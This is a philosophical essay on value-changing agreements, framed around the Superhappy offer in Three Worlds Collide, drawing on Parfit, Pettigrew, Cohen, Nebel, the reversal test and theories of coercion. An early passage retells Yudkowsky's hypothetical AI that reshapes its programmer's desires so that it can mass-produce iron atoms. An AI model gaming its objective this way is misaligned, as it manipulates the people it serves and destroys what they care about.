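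*Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008) shows how badly this standard could go wrong if followed consistently. It imagines a programmer who instructs a powerful AI to "Do what I want." The AI scores each future by how strongly the programmer in that future wants something and how much of it there is. If the programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to make, 20 units of it score 20. If the programmer strongly wants Y, 30 units of it score 60. So the AI makes the programmer strongly want Y and then produces Y in bulk. Y might be iron atoms, which are extremely stable, in which case the AI satisfies the programmer's wants but destroys the world.

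Yudkowsky argues that people do not judge the future only by whether they will later approve of it. If they did, they would ask someone to make them crave something easy to get. He compares two calculators that are given 2 + 3. One is built to find the sum, while the other computes what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct. Someone who judges an agreement only by later approval is like the second calculator. Yudkowsky thinks that when people ask what is right, they are asking a fixed question, something like what will keep their friends from getting hurt and how everyone can have more fun. Changing them so that they approve of an act does not change the answer to that question.

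A commenter on the post objected that people do alter their desires to make them easier to satisfy. Students of ascetic philosophies do this, the commenter suggested, and anyone would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another commenter answered that such people change only what they want as a means to something else, and keep their underlying values. That seems right about the juice, since whoever takes the pill wanted pleasure and health beforehand and still does. It is less convincing about asceticism, because some ascetics presumably do stop caring about comfort. But they usually have a reason for wanting to stop before they start, such as a religious one.

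Judging the outcome by later values is also difficult because those values depend on the choice. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that he will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. Whatever he does, he will later think he chose wrongly. With the Superhappy offer, by contrast, humans will be glad they accepted if they accept, and glad they refused if they refuse and the Superhappies never find them again.

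Bykvist concludes that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what it is prudent to do. The bachelor's longing for marriage is therefore no reason to marry, and the disgust of a humanity that had refused the offer would be no evidence against the life it turned down. That still leaves a comparison between how altered people feel about their life and how unaltered people feel about theirs. If nothing else counted, the programmer who adores iron atoms would easily win that comparison. Bykvist was asking only what is good for the person who chooses, so his rule also leaves out the infants, the in-laws and anyone else an agreement affects.

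### Giving each self a share

Derek Parfit thought that the connection between a person's earlier and later selves could be weak enough to matter morally. In *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit 1973), he imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who is asking as somebody else. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

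Parfit holds that being the same person over time consists in psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees. If the psychological connections between the man at twenty-five and the man at fifty are weak, the younger man's promises bind the older man less. His wife's promise is harder to escape, because she made it to the young man and may feel that the middle-aged one has no right to release her from it. The Russian uses an agreement to protect his present values from a later self, whereas the couple with the Sabbath use one to create a later self. In both cases, someone has to decide how much say each self gets.

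*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2019) argues that a person facing a choice that may change his values should think of himself as a collective of past, present and future selves, which should score each option by a weighted average of its members' values. Pettigrew recalls in a blog post that he wrote the book after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at that point might have favored staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might have favored adopting. Emigrating would raise the same problem if living in another country changed what he cared about.

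Take an agreement that scores −40 by a party's present values and +60 by its later ones, where zero means that things stay as they are. If present values have weight w and later values have the rest, the agreement scores

−40w + 60(1 − w) = 60 − 100w

This equals zero when w, the weight a party gives its present values, is 0.6. The party should accept if w is lower and refuse if it is higher.

| Weight on present values | Weight on later values | Score of the agreement |
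|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +10 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | +60 |

Counting the husband's past values can change the result. Suppose he was a devout altar boy at fifteen and would then have scored the agreement at −80. With half the weight on his present values and half on his later ones, the agreement scores +10. If he moves a tenth of the total weight from his later values to his past ones, it scores 0.1 × (−80) + 0.5 × (−40) + 0.4 × 60 = −4, and he should refuse. It is hard to say whether his past values deserve that tenth. Most people feel hardly any loyalty to a childhood ambition to drive a fire engine, but they feel some to ideals they once held, as the Russian hoped he would.

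The average means little unless all the selves use the same scale, a problem the paperclip and thumbtack makers also had. If the later self doubled all its numbers, the agreement would score +120 by later values and break even at w = 0.75. A procedure that made people want things more intensely could outweigh present values at any w below 1. Even at w = 0.9, a later score above 360 would be enough.

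One remedy is to give each self the same range, say from −100 to +100. A deal that scores −40 by present values is then always rejected if w is above about 0.71, however much the later self would like it. This protects present values, but it means choosing to treat a mild person and a passionate one as if they cared equally.

It is also unclear why the later self's values should count. If the parties refuse, nobody will ever hold the values by which they would rate the agreement at +60. The self that follows a refusal will still rate it at −40, and a party that counted that later self would refuse whatever the weights. Similarly, the devoted mother who would be glad she had a child exists only if she decides to have one. People still give weight to what she would think, perhaps because they already see something good in the kind of love she would feel. If so, their judgment depends more on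 present values than the formula suggests.

Even a party that accepts the formula may not know what to put into it. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it changes a person deeply, including what they value, and they could not have known beforehand what it would be like. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. She argues that people facing such an experience cannot assign a value to the outcome in the way ordinary decision theory requires, which would make the +60 a guess.

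One reply is to treat the guess as one more uncertainty. If the later score is equally likely to be +20 or +100, it averages +60 and the break-even weight is still 0.6. This works for a party that can put rough odds on the possibilities. Would-be parents can ask any of the billions of people who already have children. Akon can learn from the terms which values he will have, but not what having them will be like, and he has nobody to ask because no human has ever gone through what the Superhappies propose.

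### Can a compromise correct a mistake?

So far, every judge considered has been one of the parties, at an earlier or later time. Moral realists believe that there are facts about what is good that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, a party can be mistaken in what it values, and a compromise may correct the mistake or introduce one.

Suppose there is a correct weight, out of 100, for relieving suffering compared with everything else. Humans give it 60, Superhappies give it 100, and they agree to meet halfway at 80. If the correct weight is 80, both sides were wrong and are now right. If it is 60, humans were right and are now wrong, while the Superhappies are closer to the correct weight than before. If it is 70, the Superhappies are again closer, but humans are as wrong as before, with a weight that is now too high instead of too low. Two people who disagree about the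 height of a tree may do well to split the difference, because each has some evidence that the other lacks. But the terms of a deal depend heavily on bargaining power, and an advantage such as a bigger fleet is not evidence about how much weight suffering should get.

Intelligence may not be good evidence either. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He adds that this could hold even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, because an agent might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand those facts. The Superhappies' technology may therefore show only that they are good at getting what they want. Their argument that hurt children never chose pain deserves attention whoever makes it, but humans persuaded by it need no compensation for changing their minds.

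Some preferences look like mistakes. Bostrom quotes Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures normally, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on Wednesday, yet when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. An agreement that removed it would seem to correct the man, although by the values he has on Monday he would give something up and gain nothing in return.

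Anyone who denies that there are moral facts of this kind has to say what "correct" could mean. The simplest alternative to realism is that whatever you currently think is right is right for you. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on Yudkowsky's theory in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out an absurd consequence. Someone offered a pill that would make him think it right to murder twelve-year-olds could reason that murdering them would be right once he had taken it, so it was a great pill to take.

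The theory on the Arbital page tries to avoid this without treating rightness as an extra ingredient of the universe. It compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. There can be six apples even though none of them has a "6" attached. People can miscount them, and a pill that changes how many you think there are does not change how many there are. On this theory, when you ask what is right, you are asking what your present way of deciding would lead to if you knew more, had considered more arguments and understood yourself better. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies over time. Someone who wants to ban green shoes on principle might drop the idea after realizing that he is just bitter toward the people who wear them.

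"Correction" can then mean a change that the party's own values would have led to under those improved conditions. This still judges the change by present values, but it leaves room for them to grow. The Arbital page gives the example of ancient Greeks who tell an all-powerful AI to promote, among other things, glorious deaths in battle. If they had told it to do what they would want after further thought, they would not have been stuck with their original values.

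Some readers of *Morality as Fixed Computation* thought that Yudkowsky had only redescribed relativism, the view that no universal standard exists for judging between moralities. One said that an act might be good by one person's set of concerns, but that nothing objective could show that set to be more correct than another. Toby Ord agreed in the comments that the position is usually called relativism. He also asked whether the theory implied that someone whose preferences changed meant something different by "should" before and after, or that they were wrong at one of those times.

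Yudkowsky answered that a change in values is moral progress if it follows from the person's own starting point. If an unwanted outside force reprograms the person's brain, it harms them, and something other than "should" then directs what they do. On his view, two people could reach the same values, one through moral progress and the other through harm.

A realist who thinks eating children is wrong will say that the Babyeaters have made a terrible mistake, which the Superhappies would correct through the agreement. On Yudkowsky's theory, the Babyeaters may have made no mistake, because they are succeeding at something other than what humans mean by "right". Humans can still call the change an enormous improvement and want to bring it about, but they cannot say that the Babyeaters would see it as one if they thought more clearly.

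Under the theory, a party can also judge an agreement clause by clause. Humans who knew more and had thought longer might well decide to give up bodily pain, since many already half want to. But it is hard to think of any fact or argument that would lead them to start eating infants, which the Superhappy offer includes only because the Babyeaters want it.

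## Is losing a value bad even if the outcome is good?

Suppose the Jewish wife stops caring about strict observance, as she agreed to try to do. She made the agreement freely, the marriage is happy and the children are thriving. Her life is good both by the values she held on her wedding day and by those she holds now. Some people would still say that something bad happened when she stopped caring, even if much good came with it.

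People who object when someone loses a value may mean that she has betrayed herself, that the world has lost something precious, or that she is no longer the same person. One of these complaints can apply to an agreement even if the others don't.

### Betraying a commitment

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that certain commitments make a person's life her own. On this view, a deep commitment is more than a strong preference, and a person should not be ready to give it up whenever someone offers enough in return. If the wife would drop strict observance for a big enough house, her friends would doubt that she had ever been committed to it. Someone who bargains over such commitments risks her integrity, even if she gets a good deal.

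Martin Benjamin, another philosopher, replied that some compromises preserve integrity. This is easy to see when a compromise covers only conduct. An opponent of euthanasia may accept a law allowing it because she also cares about living peacefully with people who disagree with her. She still thinks the killings are wrong, says so, and can campaign to repeal the law.

The reply is harder to apply when the commitment itself changes. If the agreement had made her approve of euthanasia, she could no longer point to a belief she had kept throughout. But she would also no longer have to live under a law she thought monstrous, so her convictions would fit her circumstances better than after an ordinary compromise. Agreements that change values are good for integrity if it means that kind of fit, but if it means staying faithful to what you cared about, they damage it unless the reason for the change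 came from something else you cared about.

Benjamin's reply can still hold after some changes of value, because a person often still has reasons that explain why she agreed. The wife may have relaxed about observance because she loves her husband and wants peace with his parents. Her younger self would have understood that, even if it made her sad. Akon also has reasons of his own for accepting the Superhappy offer, since he thinks it is fair. The reply would fail if an agreement replaced everything a person could use to explain why she had agreed.

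None of this shows that losing a value is bad in itself. If a pacifist decides that some wars are justified after an army invades his country, he has lost a value completely, but he has not betrayed himself. People would say he had betrayed himself if he had changed his mind in return for a promotion. They would be objecting to the kind of reason he changed for, so the objection concerns the manner of change more than the loss.

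Integrity is also as much a reason to keep bad commitments as good ones. A Babyeater who gave up eating children to avoid a war would be abandoning his central moral commitment, but few humans would want the children to keep dying to preserve his integrity.

### Replacing something valuable

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that valuable things are worth keeping even when something better could replace them. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, calls this principle conservatism, though it has little to do with party politics. Cohen imagined someone who happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to produce a somewhat better one. He thought such a person cares only about the beauty the statue contains, not about the statue itself.

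The principle is most convincing when applied to people. In the Bible, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Nebel points out that the new children don't make up for the loss of the old ones, and that Job has reason to regret the exchange however well it turned out.

Cohen's reason for keeping things can be outweighed. Suppose a statue is worth 100 and its replacement would be worth 103. Someone who only adds up value will swap them, while someone who thinks the existing statue deserves 5 points' worth of loyalty will not. If the replacement would be worth 120, both will make the exchange. The numbers are crude, because Cohen did not think of loyalty as extra value in the statue, but they show that the principle can raise the standard for a change without forbidding it.

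Nebel reads Cohen's principle as covering practices and traditions as well as objects. Whether it also covers values depends on what is lost. When the wife drifts away from strict observance, the tradition survives because other families keep it up, but her devotion to it ends. If that devotion was valuable in its own right, as a friendship is, then the principle gives some reason to preserve it, even if what replaces it is just as good.

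But some good things don't merit this loyalty. In a later paper, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) gives the examples of sandcastles and chalk drawings on city sidewalks. People may be sorry to see them go, but have no reason to make them last forever. Someone enjoying a pleasant sensation also has no reason to hold on to it when a slightly better one is available. A lifelong religious devotion seems closer to the statue than to the sandcastle, while a fourteen-year-old's passion for a band may be closer to the sandcastle.

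People can also be attached to a kind of thing without being attached to each instance of it. Nebel imagines that people lose the capacity for sexual pleasure but become better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure. He suggests that the loss would be regrettable in itself, even if they felt better overall. The Superhappies propose something similar. Many other people still have devotion like the wife's, but if every human stops hurting when others hurt, that form of human sympathy disappears. Cohen's principle therefore counts more heavily against an agreement that covers a whole species than against one between two people.

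Cohen's principle has a problem once the change has happened. All Souls, an Oxford college, was one of his favorite examples of something worth preserving. Nebel supposes that it admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, and that someone can then reverse all this. Cohen would surely want the reversal. But his principle favors valuable things that exist now, so it gives a reason to keep the new college, if that has any value, and no reason to restore the old one. Like the case for judging by present values, it would support humanity's new values as soon as the Superhappies had imposed them, so it cannot show that the old ones were better.

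The philosopher Samuel Scheffler bases his version of the principle on people's attachments. As Nebel presents it, people have reason to preserve something if it is worth valuing and they value it. Attachment requires acquaintance, so they cannot yet be attached to a replacement that does not exist. This fits Akon's position well, because he knows what human sympathy is like and cares about it, but he can't feel loyalty to a form of love that no human has experienced. It fits the altered Akon less well, because the alteration removes the attachment that gave him his reason to preserve human sympathy.

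Nebel prefers to base the reason on concern for valuable things that can themselves fare well or badly, as a person can. Nothing is good or bad for a love of the Sabbath, so it is not one of those things. If Nebel is right, the wife's devotion deserves protection, and its loss is bad, only because of what it does for her or for others.

On all these views, a thing must have value to be worth preserving. A Babyeater is deeply attached to his love of eating children, but someone who thinks that love has no value can let it go without regret. Anyone who uses Cohen's argument against an agreement must therefore first decide which of the parties' values are good, since the argument does not apply to a value merely because someone holds it.

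### Becoming someone else

When the Superhappies make their offer, the human ship's pilot protests that they want to turn people into something inhuman. One reader of the story compared such changes to killing. He wrote that lobotomizing him would in effect be murder because he would no longer exist, and he said the same about a procedure that did him no harm but made him a completely different person. He also wrote that forcing the Jews to give up Judaism and leave Israel would be genocide, because there would no longer be Jews as they see themselves.

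Another reader agreed that a large enough change to someone's brain kills that person, but denied that a culture is a person. This reader thought genocide is horrific because of the murders, and that the loss of a group's distinguishing features is not what makes it a crime. (The legal definition is wider, since the Genocide Convention of 1948 also covers forcibly transferring a group's children to another group, if the aim is to destroy the group.) The reader thought humans could in principle end the Babyeaters' practice by modifying the young before they became aware, without killing or altering anyone who was already aware.

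A culture can end without anyone dying early. Suppose every observant Jew lives a full life, and all their children freely decide not to be observant. Nobody has been killed or turned into someone else, but a way of life thousands of years old is gone. Cohen's principle describes that loss better than a comparison with murder does.

The comparison also fits most changes in one person poorly. A murdered woman never sees her children again, while the wife who has stopped caring about strict observance still lives with her family, remembers her wedding and has plans for next year. Parfit, who thought that the connections between earlier and later selves come in degrees, would say that she keeps much of what matters in survival.

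A larger change would preserve less. A third reader asked the first whether he also considered such a procedure a birth. If one person has gone, another has arrived, and the new person may have an excellent life. But the new life doesn't necessarily make up for the lost one. Nebel notes that classical utilitarians think morality can require ending a worthwhile life to create a new one, and that many people reject their theory for this reason. If altering someone kills them, it is a very serious matter, however happy the new person is.

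People have no neutral way of deciding when a change in someone's values amounts to killing him. Friends may say that a gentle man who turns cruel after a head injury is not the man they knew, but that a cruel man who turns gentle has finally grown up, even if both men changed by the same amount. If people call someone a different person partly because they dislike the change, they cannot use that judgment as evidence that the change is bad.

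Even a perfect test of whether someone is still the same person would not settle whether the change was good. A musician who wakes up indifferent to music is plainly the same person, but has suffered a serious loss. A Babyeater who comes to love his children as humans love theirs may be a different person, but his children are much better off. A change that produces a new person can therefore be an improvement, at least for everyone else.

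### The charge of status quo bias

All these objections might simply come from a preference for the familiar. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including their current service.

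| Customers' current service | Chose to keep it | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 60.2 percent | 5.7 percent |
| Less reliable | 58.3 percent | 5.8 percent |

Some customers may have moved somewhere with service that suited them, or bought a generator. But Bostrom and Ord say that further experiments on status quo bias have ruled out many explanations of this sort, such as the cost of switching or the effort of thinking the choice through.

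They propose the reversal test to detect the bias in moral judgments. If someone thinks it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction, and also bad to change it in the other, they are claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. This would be a remarkable coincidence, so they should explain it. If they can't, they may have status quo bias.

Their main example is intelligence. Many people think that safely raising everyone's intelligence would have bad results, but hardly any of them would want to lower it. The test works the same way for pain. If the amount that people can hurt today is 100, someone who rejects the Superhappy offer can first consider a reduction to 90, so that a toothache or a broken leg hurts slightly less. If she thinks this would make the world worse, she should consider an increase to 110. Almost nobody wants toothaches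 to hurt more, and if she rejects the increase too, she has to explain why 100 is the right amount.

She might say that evolution set it there. Pain warns people about injuries, and people who felt much less of it would have died younger. Bostrom and Ord accept arguments like this for some traits, such as the size of the heart relative to the body. But they point out that evolution favors reproduction, which may have little to do with how well people's lives go, and that the environment has changed since humans evolved. The agony that once kept an injured hunter still doesn't help a patient recovering from surgery.

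She might appeal to the burdens of moving from one level to the other. For example, the United States may be right to keep its old units even if the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. Bostrom and Ord reply that such burdens come only once, while the benefits last. This is persuasive for rewriting school curricula, one of their examples, but less so for the Superhappy offer. In the "Normal Ending", many people kill themselves and their children before the change arrives, so they never receive its benefits.

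Or she might say that the results are too uncertain, since less pain could weaken people's caution or sympathy in ways nobody foresees. Bostrom and Ord answer that the unexpected results could also be good. They imagine apelike human ancestors debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, unable to foresee music or poetry. Uncertainty is a reason to refuse only if the possible losses are larger than the possible gains when both are weighted by their probability.

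Finally, she might say that improving people doesn't benefit them if it turns them into someone else. Bostrom and Ord concede that a radical enhancement might do this, and that it might be bad for the person who existed before. But they reply, much as one reader of the story did, that growing up also changes people profoundly, and nobody thinks it is bad for them.

Even if she concedes that 90 would be better than 100, she has not agreed to 0, which is what the Superhappies want. The best level might be 30. Bostrom and Ord say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because it is less of a coincidence if the best level lies somewhere within a wide range. The test can show that someone's attachment to the present amount of pain is suspect without showing that they should want to abolish pain.

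Other parts of the offer give different results:

| What changes | What the offer does | The opposite change | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people can hurt | Removes bodily pain | More pain | Anyone who also opposes a small reduction has something to explain |
| How much people hurt when others hurt | Removes painful sympathy | More painful sympathy | Anyone who would welcome more is not defending the status quo |
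| How many infants people eat | Raises it from none to most of those born | None, since it cannot go below zero | The test does not apply |

The second row matters because Akon feared losing sympathy, not pain as such. Many people think humans feel too little sympathy for one another, so they can oppose losing any of it without claiming that the present amount is ideal. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement partly because it would give parents more control over their children. He seems to think parents already have too much control, so his view may pass the test.

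### A poison that wears off

Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the double reversal test. In it, a chemical that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply. Scientists develop a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and everyone takes it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so people will soon be more intelligent than before the accident. It would be absurd to add more of the chemical to prevent this. But if it is good to end up more intelligent this way, it should have been good to take the treatment even without the chemical.

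Suppose a gas makes everything hurt twice as much, from toothache to grief. People take a permanent treatment that halves their sensitivity, which brings pain back to its usual level. When the gas clears, everything will hurt half as much as it did before the gas. Hardly anyone would release more gas to restore the usual level of pain.

Bostrom and Ord suggest repeating such a story several times. If the gas came and went five times, and each new treatment halved the pain, it would fall from 100 to about 3. Someone who wants to keep pain needs to say when she would start releasing gas. She might have a sensible answer, such as the point where a friend's death no longer hurts. But she would have to admit that people now suffer much more than her reasons require.

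The same method can also support people who want to refuse the offer. Suppose the chemical in the water makes people callous, and they take a permanent treatment that deepens their sympathy enough to offset it. When the chemical disappears, they will care about one another more than people do today. If it would be absurd to put the chemical back, then more sympathy would be an improvement, and an agreement that removed sympathy would be a change for the worse. The Superhappies could answer that people might be just as eager to help if sympathy didn't hurt them. The two sides would then disagree about what is good in sympathy, and neither version of the test can settle that.

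Both versions of the test also apply only to consequences. Bostrom and Ord set aside the possibilities that some acts are wrong whatever their results and that an outcome's value depends on how it came about. A person who objects to the Superhappies' threats, or who thinks that accepting would betray her commitments, can fail the test when it is applied to pain and still have those objections.

### Can loyalty to the present be rational?

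Nebel thinks Cohen's principle can partly answer the test. If existing valuable things merit preserving, it is no coincidence that changes in both directions look bad, because both would damage something people have reason to keep. Raising or lowering human intelligence, for example, might destroy existing ways of life. He considers this answer only partial because the benefits of a change may still outweigh the loss.

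The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that people are known to have an irrational preference for the status quo, and that Cohen's principle turns this bias into a theory. If so, using the principle to answer the charge of bias would be circular, because the principle would itself be an expression of the bias.

The objection would be stronger if people felt loyal to everything that exists, but they don't. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British drivers to the right side of the road without expense or confusion. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because it is the current side. The same people would be appalled if the genie offered to replace their children with slightly better ones. They seem to distinguish valuable things from merely familiar ones, which they wouldn't do if they blindly preferred the status quo. This doesn't prove that their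 loyalty is always rational. With pain, for example, it is hard to say whether people are loyal to something valuable or just used to it.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet the test's burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, defends status quo bias more directly, suggesting that inborn inclinations like it probably still have some adaptive value. That is a reason for caution when a change resembles the changes our ancestors faced. But they never had to decide whether to accept new values from a more powerful neighbor, so the bias has no record of success with such offers.

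Even if loyalty to existing values is rational, it gives each party a reason to keep whatever values it already has. Nebel describes how someone can reasonably prefer x to y while x exists, but would have preferred y to x if y had existed instead. Humans who had never felt pain would have the same kind of reason to refuse it, even if it came with a deeper form of sympathy. A person can therefore turn down the Superhappy offer out of loyalty without believing that human lives are better than Superhappy ones. The Superhappies apparently felt much less loyalty to their own way of life, since they volunteered to start eating infants.

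## Consent, pressure and change from outside

Suppose the Catholic man's parents tell his Jewish fiancée that they will stay away from the wedding unless she agrees to become less observant. She agrees, and over the years her values change just as they would have without the threat. The marriage is equally happy, but many people would think worse of the agreement because his parents pushed her into it.

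To judge whether she chose the change, we would want to know whether she could have refused and what she would have lost by refusing. She may also have agreed on behalf of people who had no say, such as her future children.

### Could anyone have refused the Superhappies?

The reader who called the Superhappy offer "not a compromise, but an order" also thought that the aliens' niceness revealed nothing about their intentions. Another reader, commenting on *Three Worlds Decide*, the part of the novella with the offer, asked why anyone thought the crew could refuse. This reader thought that refusing without a better proposal ready would have meant instant death, and that the Superhappies would then have altered humanity anyway.

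Akon did have an alternative, however. The crew could have blown up the star where the ships had met, but that would have killed them and prevented any rescue of the Babyeaters' children. People who say they had no choice usually mean that every alternative was unacceptable, and this one was unacceptable mainly because of what it would have done to the children rather than to the crew.

How the Superhappies negotiated also put pressure on Akon. One reader noticed that they spoke by live video rather than text, and that their speeches seemed designed to work on human emotions. The crew estimate that Superhappies think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans, so a minute of Akon's time gives the negotiator at least a quarter of an hour of hers. She asks him to decide quickly because Babyeater children are dying in agony while he deliberates. Her reason is true, but hurrying still leaves him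 less time to think.

Even so, the Superhappies may not have coerced him. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener reports that most theorists count a threat as coercion only if the victim gives in because of it. If a robbery victim thinks the gun is fake but hands over his money because he pities the robber, the robber has not coerced him. Akon accepts because he believes the Superhappies have cooperated as fairly as they could and that humanity should do the same. If that is his real reason, they threatened him without coercing him. But someone facing overwhelming force has a strong motive to find the terms fair, so even Akon may not know why he accepted.

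### Threats, offers and baselines

A robber who says "your money or your life" makes a threat, and an employer who promises wages for work makes an offer. Kiener defines a threat as a proposal to make people worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline situation to compare with. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the debate, pointed out that the baseline could be what normally happens or what morally ought to happen.

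In Nozick's example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, which is that nobody beats the slave or owns him. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him.

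The same thing happens with the Superhappies. The earlier ratings were 100 for present human life, 60 for the Superhappy terms and 50 for the same changes without compensation. Once the Superhappies have arrived and made up their minds, humans can expect 50, so the terms look like an offer worth 10 points. Compared with life before they arrived, refusing leaves humans 50 points worse off, so the terms come with a threat. If the baseline were simply what people can expect, anyone strong enough to worsen other people's prospects could turn a threat into an offer.

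Harry Frankfurt proposed a different baseline. His "subtraction baseline" is, roughly, how things would stand if the proposer played no part. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they normally would be, but he is only making them a poorer offer, because without him they could not buy his goods at any price.

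The choice of baseline also matters in real cases where someone agrees to change what they want. Kiener mentions offers to release sex offenders early if they consent to chemical castration, which uses drugs to reduce sexual desire. In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of homosexual acts, and he accepted hormone treatment instead of prison. Compared with the usual punishment at the time, the court was offering him something better. But the court should not have been punishing him at all, so by the moral baseline it was threatening him. That objection does not apply to a man serving a just sentence for rape.

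| Proposal | Compared with what people can expect | Compared with what ought to happen | Compared with the proposer's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slave owner will skip a beating in return for a task | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| The merchant will sell, but at a higher price than before | Threat | Offer, if he may set his own prices | Offer |
| The court will accept hormone treatment instead of prison for Turing | Offer | Threat | Threat |
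| The Superhappies will compensate humans for the changes | Offer, once they have arrived | Depends on whether they may use force to protect human children | Threat |

Some philosophers think that offers can be coercive too. Kiener cites Zimmerman's view that an offer is coercive if the person making it also keeps the other person from something better, as when someone offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking for another. On this view the Superhappies' offer is coercive, since humans would prefer to be left alone and the Superhappies will not leave them alone. Joel Feinberg went further. He thought a rich man coerces a poor woman if he agrees to pay for her child's life-saving treatment only in exchange for sex, even though he did nothing to make the child ill. If the Superhappies had found humanity dying of a plague and offered a cure on the same terms, Feinberg could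 still call the offer coercive, but Zimmerman could not.

The table's hardest entry to fill in depends on a moral judgment. Alan Wertheimer and others hold that a proposal is coercive only if it is illegitimate. An employer coerces by saying "sleep with me or I will fire you" but not by saying "do your job or I will fire you." Wertheimer adds that the victim must be entitled to give in. For example, a threatened person may damage a car to save his arm, but may not kill someone to save his flowers.

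Under this theory, whether the Superhappies are coercing humanity depends on whether they may use force to spare human children pain. If they may, they are like a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot; otherwise, they are like the robber. The charge of coercion therefore cannot show that they are in the wrong, because anyone who makes it must already think they are.

Other philosophers define coercion without moral terms and say that the officer and the robber both coerce. This definition makes the Superhappy offer easier to classify but leaves open whether the coercion is wrong. Kiener notes that defenders of this approach often admit that they need some value judgment to explain when coercion makes consent invalid.

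Definitions of coercion can also give odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes a theorist who accepts that if Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith offers to stop for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones. By the same reasoning, humans who gave up pain only in exchange for jokes and art would be coercing the Superhappies, whom human pain hurts. That seems wrong when people are just living as they always have, though it seems right for one reader's suggestion that humans threaten to injure themselves unless the Superhappies improved the terms.

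A threat can also be wrong without making consent invalid. Kiener's example is a threat to break someone's window unless they consent to something. The person threatened could often refuse and demand compensation for the window. The parents' threat to miss the wedding is more painful, but the couple could still marry without them. Her consent is probably valid, although she can justifiably resent how the parents got it.

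### What power does to the terms

In Tomasik's account of compromise, each side's share depends on its chance of winning if the conflict continued. He recognizes that this conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say, but he thinks bargains are "necessarily weighted by power."

Power also affects how much anyone can learn from a party's agreement. Tomasik's evenly matched ecologists and welfarists would each accept only a deal worth more than the 50 they expected from a fight. A party with a 1 percent chance of winning would accept anything worth more than 1, so its agreement shows only that the deal is better than almost nothing.

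The Superhappies offered humanity more than they had to, which is partly why Akon thought them fair. But they treated refusal less fairly. Yudkowsky explained in a comment that, from the Superhappies' point of view, the Babyeaters had already stopped cooperating when they turned down the bargain, so destroying the Babyeaters' ship did not break any peace. If turning down an offer counts as starting a conflict, nobody can refuse safely, however good the terms are.

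*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that most philosophers since Nozick have explained coercion by how the victim's situation changes. Kiener describes Scott Anderson's alternative, in which one party coerces another when it uses a large power advantage to limit what the other can do. On this view, the Superhappies would be coercing humanity even if their terms were excellent. The crew's plan to sterilize or imprison adult Babyeaters would also be coercion.

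Some readers looked for ways to increase humanity's bargaining power. One wanted to rig stars to explode and then demand that the Superhappies alter themselves until they would no longer consider changing humans without the humans' full consent. If the threat had worked, the terms would have moved a long way toward human values, but nobody would have learned which values were better.

That is no reason to always wish the weaker side had more power. Tomasik thinks that any compromise between slavery's opponents and Joe, his example of a farmer who believes in slavery, would be more than 99 percent against slavery, because Joe's side has so little power over the future. Hardly anyone would want Joe's side to have more power so that he could get a better deal.

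### Agreeing on behalf of everyone else

Akon runs a ship, and his society trains administrators to listen to advice and then decide alone. If he makes an indefensible mistake, he will lose his job and the salary that has built up over 120 years. He is therefore accountable for the expedition, but nobody on Earth chose him to speak for humanity. One reader asked since when decisions belonged to a species instead of to individuals. Another asked how the humans knew that the Superhappy crew represented the rest of their kind.

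The negotiator took Akon's answer as evidence of what other humans would say. Suppose she begins by thinking it equally likely that 90 percent of humans would accept and that 10 percent would. After Akon says yes, the odds are nine to one in favor of the higher figure. She should now expect 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82 percent to accept, up from 50 percent before he answered. She should still expect 18 percent to refuse, which on Huygens alone would be 2.7 billion people.

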